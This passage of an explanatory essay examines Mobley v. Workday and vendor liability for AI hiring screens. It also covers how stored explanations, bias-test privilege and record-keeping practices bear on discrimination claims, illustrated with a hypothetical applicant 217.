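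The main American case on vendors' liability is *Mobley v. Workday*. It concerns discrimination, whereas the Eightfold suit concerns applicants' access to reports about them. Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software, which employers use to collect and screen applications, and was rejected every time. One rejection reached him at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied.

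Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California let job applicant Derek Mobley sue Workday as an agent of the employers that used its software to screen applicants (*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss*, 2024). Federal laws against discrimination by race, age and disability count an employer's agent as an employer. Lin held that a vendor can be such an agent if employers hand it a traditional part of hiring, such as rejecting applicants. The maker of a spreadsheet program is not an agent when an employer uses it to sort applicants by birthdate and remove everyone over 40, because the program takes no part in choosing. Mobley had plausibly alleged that Workday's software did take part. Lin counted recommending applicants as taking part, so a vendor can't assume it is protected because a recruiter makes the final decision.

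Lin also asked about a vendor that knowingly sells unwitting employers a tool that screens out graduates of historically Black colleges. Workday's lawyer accepted that nobody could sue an employer for intentional discrimination unless the employer knew what the tool did. Lin reasoned that if the vendor weren't liable either, nobody would be liable for the intentional discrimination.

An explanation could supply that knowledge. If the screen showed "college attended: −8" on file after file, the employer would struggle to claim ignorance. Turning explanations off would not remove the legal risk, because applicants can also sue over disparate impact, which occurs when a practice disproportionately harms a protected group, regardless of intent. Lin let Mobley's disparate-impact claims proceed but dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination, because knowing that a tool has discriminatory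 effects is not the same as intending them.

The order also shows that recruiters can be blamed without being legally liable. It cites an appeals court's 1993 ruling that individual supervisors are not personally liable under the federal laws against age, race and sex discrimination at work. Under those laws, a recruiter who takes the blame might lose a reputation or a job, but the employer, and perhaps the vendor, would pay the damages.

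Later rulings have mostly let the case proceed. HR Dive reported that in March 2026 Lin held that the federal law on age discrimination covers job applicants as well as employees. In June she allowed claims under California law. She also let one applicant argue that Workday's tools had discriminated against her over asthma and a past cancer by screening for signs of medical leave and recovery. According to ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’*, the alleged signs included gaps in employment history, the same factor that lowered applicant 217's score by nine points. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* records that in July she refused to let Workday appeal the age ruling early.

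These decisions concern what the applicants may try to prove. No court has found that Workday's tools discriminated or that Workday acted as an agent. More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim, and in September the applicants asked to bring their other claims as a group too. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes the company's reply of 10 November. Workday says that recruiters at each employer decided whom to reject, so a court would have to examine the decisions job by job. It also says that applicants reported the same results at the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as at nearly 500 that had not. The applicants argue that the same screening logic harmed them across employers, according to Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*. Lin will hear both sides on 9 March 2027.

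### What a stored explanation can prove

Records of explanations could settle part of this argument. To belong to the group in the age claim, applicants must show that Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened them, and Workday says there is no evidence of this for the overwhelming majority. The more useful of the two letters to applicant 217 included the score and disclosed that no recruiter had read the file, so it would have provided that kind of evidence on the day of the rejection.

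The same record can help either side. The table imagines that applicant 217 sues over the employment gap.

| What the company kept | How it could help the company | How it could help applicant 217 |
|---|---|---|
| "SQL missing: −14. Employment gap: −9." | SQL counted for more than the gap. | The AI penalised gaps, which may disadvantage people who took medical leave. |
| A rerun without the gap, scoring 53 | The AI would have rejected the applicant anyway. | The gap cost seven points, enough to cause other rejections. |
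| A narrative about "stronger data skills" | The recruiter had a job-related reason at the time. | The résumé lists SQL, so the reason was wrong. |
| A log of what the recruiter opened, and for how long | A person considered the file. | The recruiter spent nine seconds on it. |

According to the 2024 order, someone who claims disparate impact must identify a specific practice, show that it harms a protected group, and show that the practice causes the harm. A stored list of factors helps identify the practice, and 400 lists help show the harm and its cause. The company might win against applicant 217, whose score would still have been below 60 without the gap, and then lose to someone who scored 55 and would have reached 62 without it.

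A stored narrative is good evidence of what the recruiter read, and so of what the company knew, but it does not reliably show why the AI rejected the applicant. To find the real reason, a court needs the file as the AI read it and the same version of the system, so that an expert can repeat the run. A company that has kept only the narrative may end up defending a reason that was not the real one.

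### Writing less down

Organisations that might have to disclose their records have a reason to control what they record, and lawyers already advise them to. In May 2026, a magistrate judge in the Workday case refused to make the company hand over its bias tests. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that attorney-client privilege, which keeps legal advice confidential, protected the tests. Workday's lawyers had selected the data, the purpose was legal advice, and the company had not sent the results to a regulator. However, the judge ordered Workday to produce reports on its own workforce, because it uses the same AI tools to hire.

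Law firms quickly turned the ruling into practical advice. Maatman and colleagues advise companies to have lawyers direct their bias tests. Houston Harbaugh's *The Black Box Stays Partially Closed*, written for defence lawyers, calls the ruling a roadmap and recommends keeping confidential tests separate from those done for regulators. It also recommends never citing a favourable result in court unless the company is willing to release the data. These sources clearly show what lawyers recommend, but not how many companies follow the advice. Confidential advice may also lead some companies to run tests they might otherwise avoid for fear of the results.

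Applicants have also struggled to get records that nobody claims are privileged. CDF Labor Law (2026) reports that the court found Workday did not control the applicants' data, because its contract with customers says that the customers own it. Some customers, when asked for the same data, told the applicants to try Workday. According to Workday, the data the applicants did obtain contained no ages, so their expert could not analyse age. Stored explanations could be just as hard to obtain if a contract leaves them with hundreds of separate employers.

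Explanations on a recruiter's screen would be harder to protect than bias tests, because the company shows them to staff for an ordinary business purpose. A cautious company might therefore ask its vendor to make the explanations vaguer, or switch them off. No published study appears to have measured whether companies do this. They also have reasons not to, since some laws require them to give reasons for their decisions, and a company without records may be unable to show that it rejected someone on relevant grounds. The law firm Houston Harbaugh tells companies to preserve their test data to avoid accusations of destroying evidence.

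A list of required records, set by law or contract before anyone applies, would leave less room for such calculations. The logs that Sharma and Molamohammadi recommend would be a start. Lima and colleagues favour a wider framework, reviewability, which extends the record from the decision to commission the system through any later investigation. For applicant 217, the essential entries would fit on one page: the facts the AI read, the version that scored them, the reasons it displayed, whether the recruiter opened the résumé, and what the recruiter thought before seeing the word "reject".
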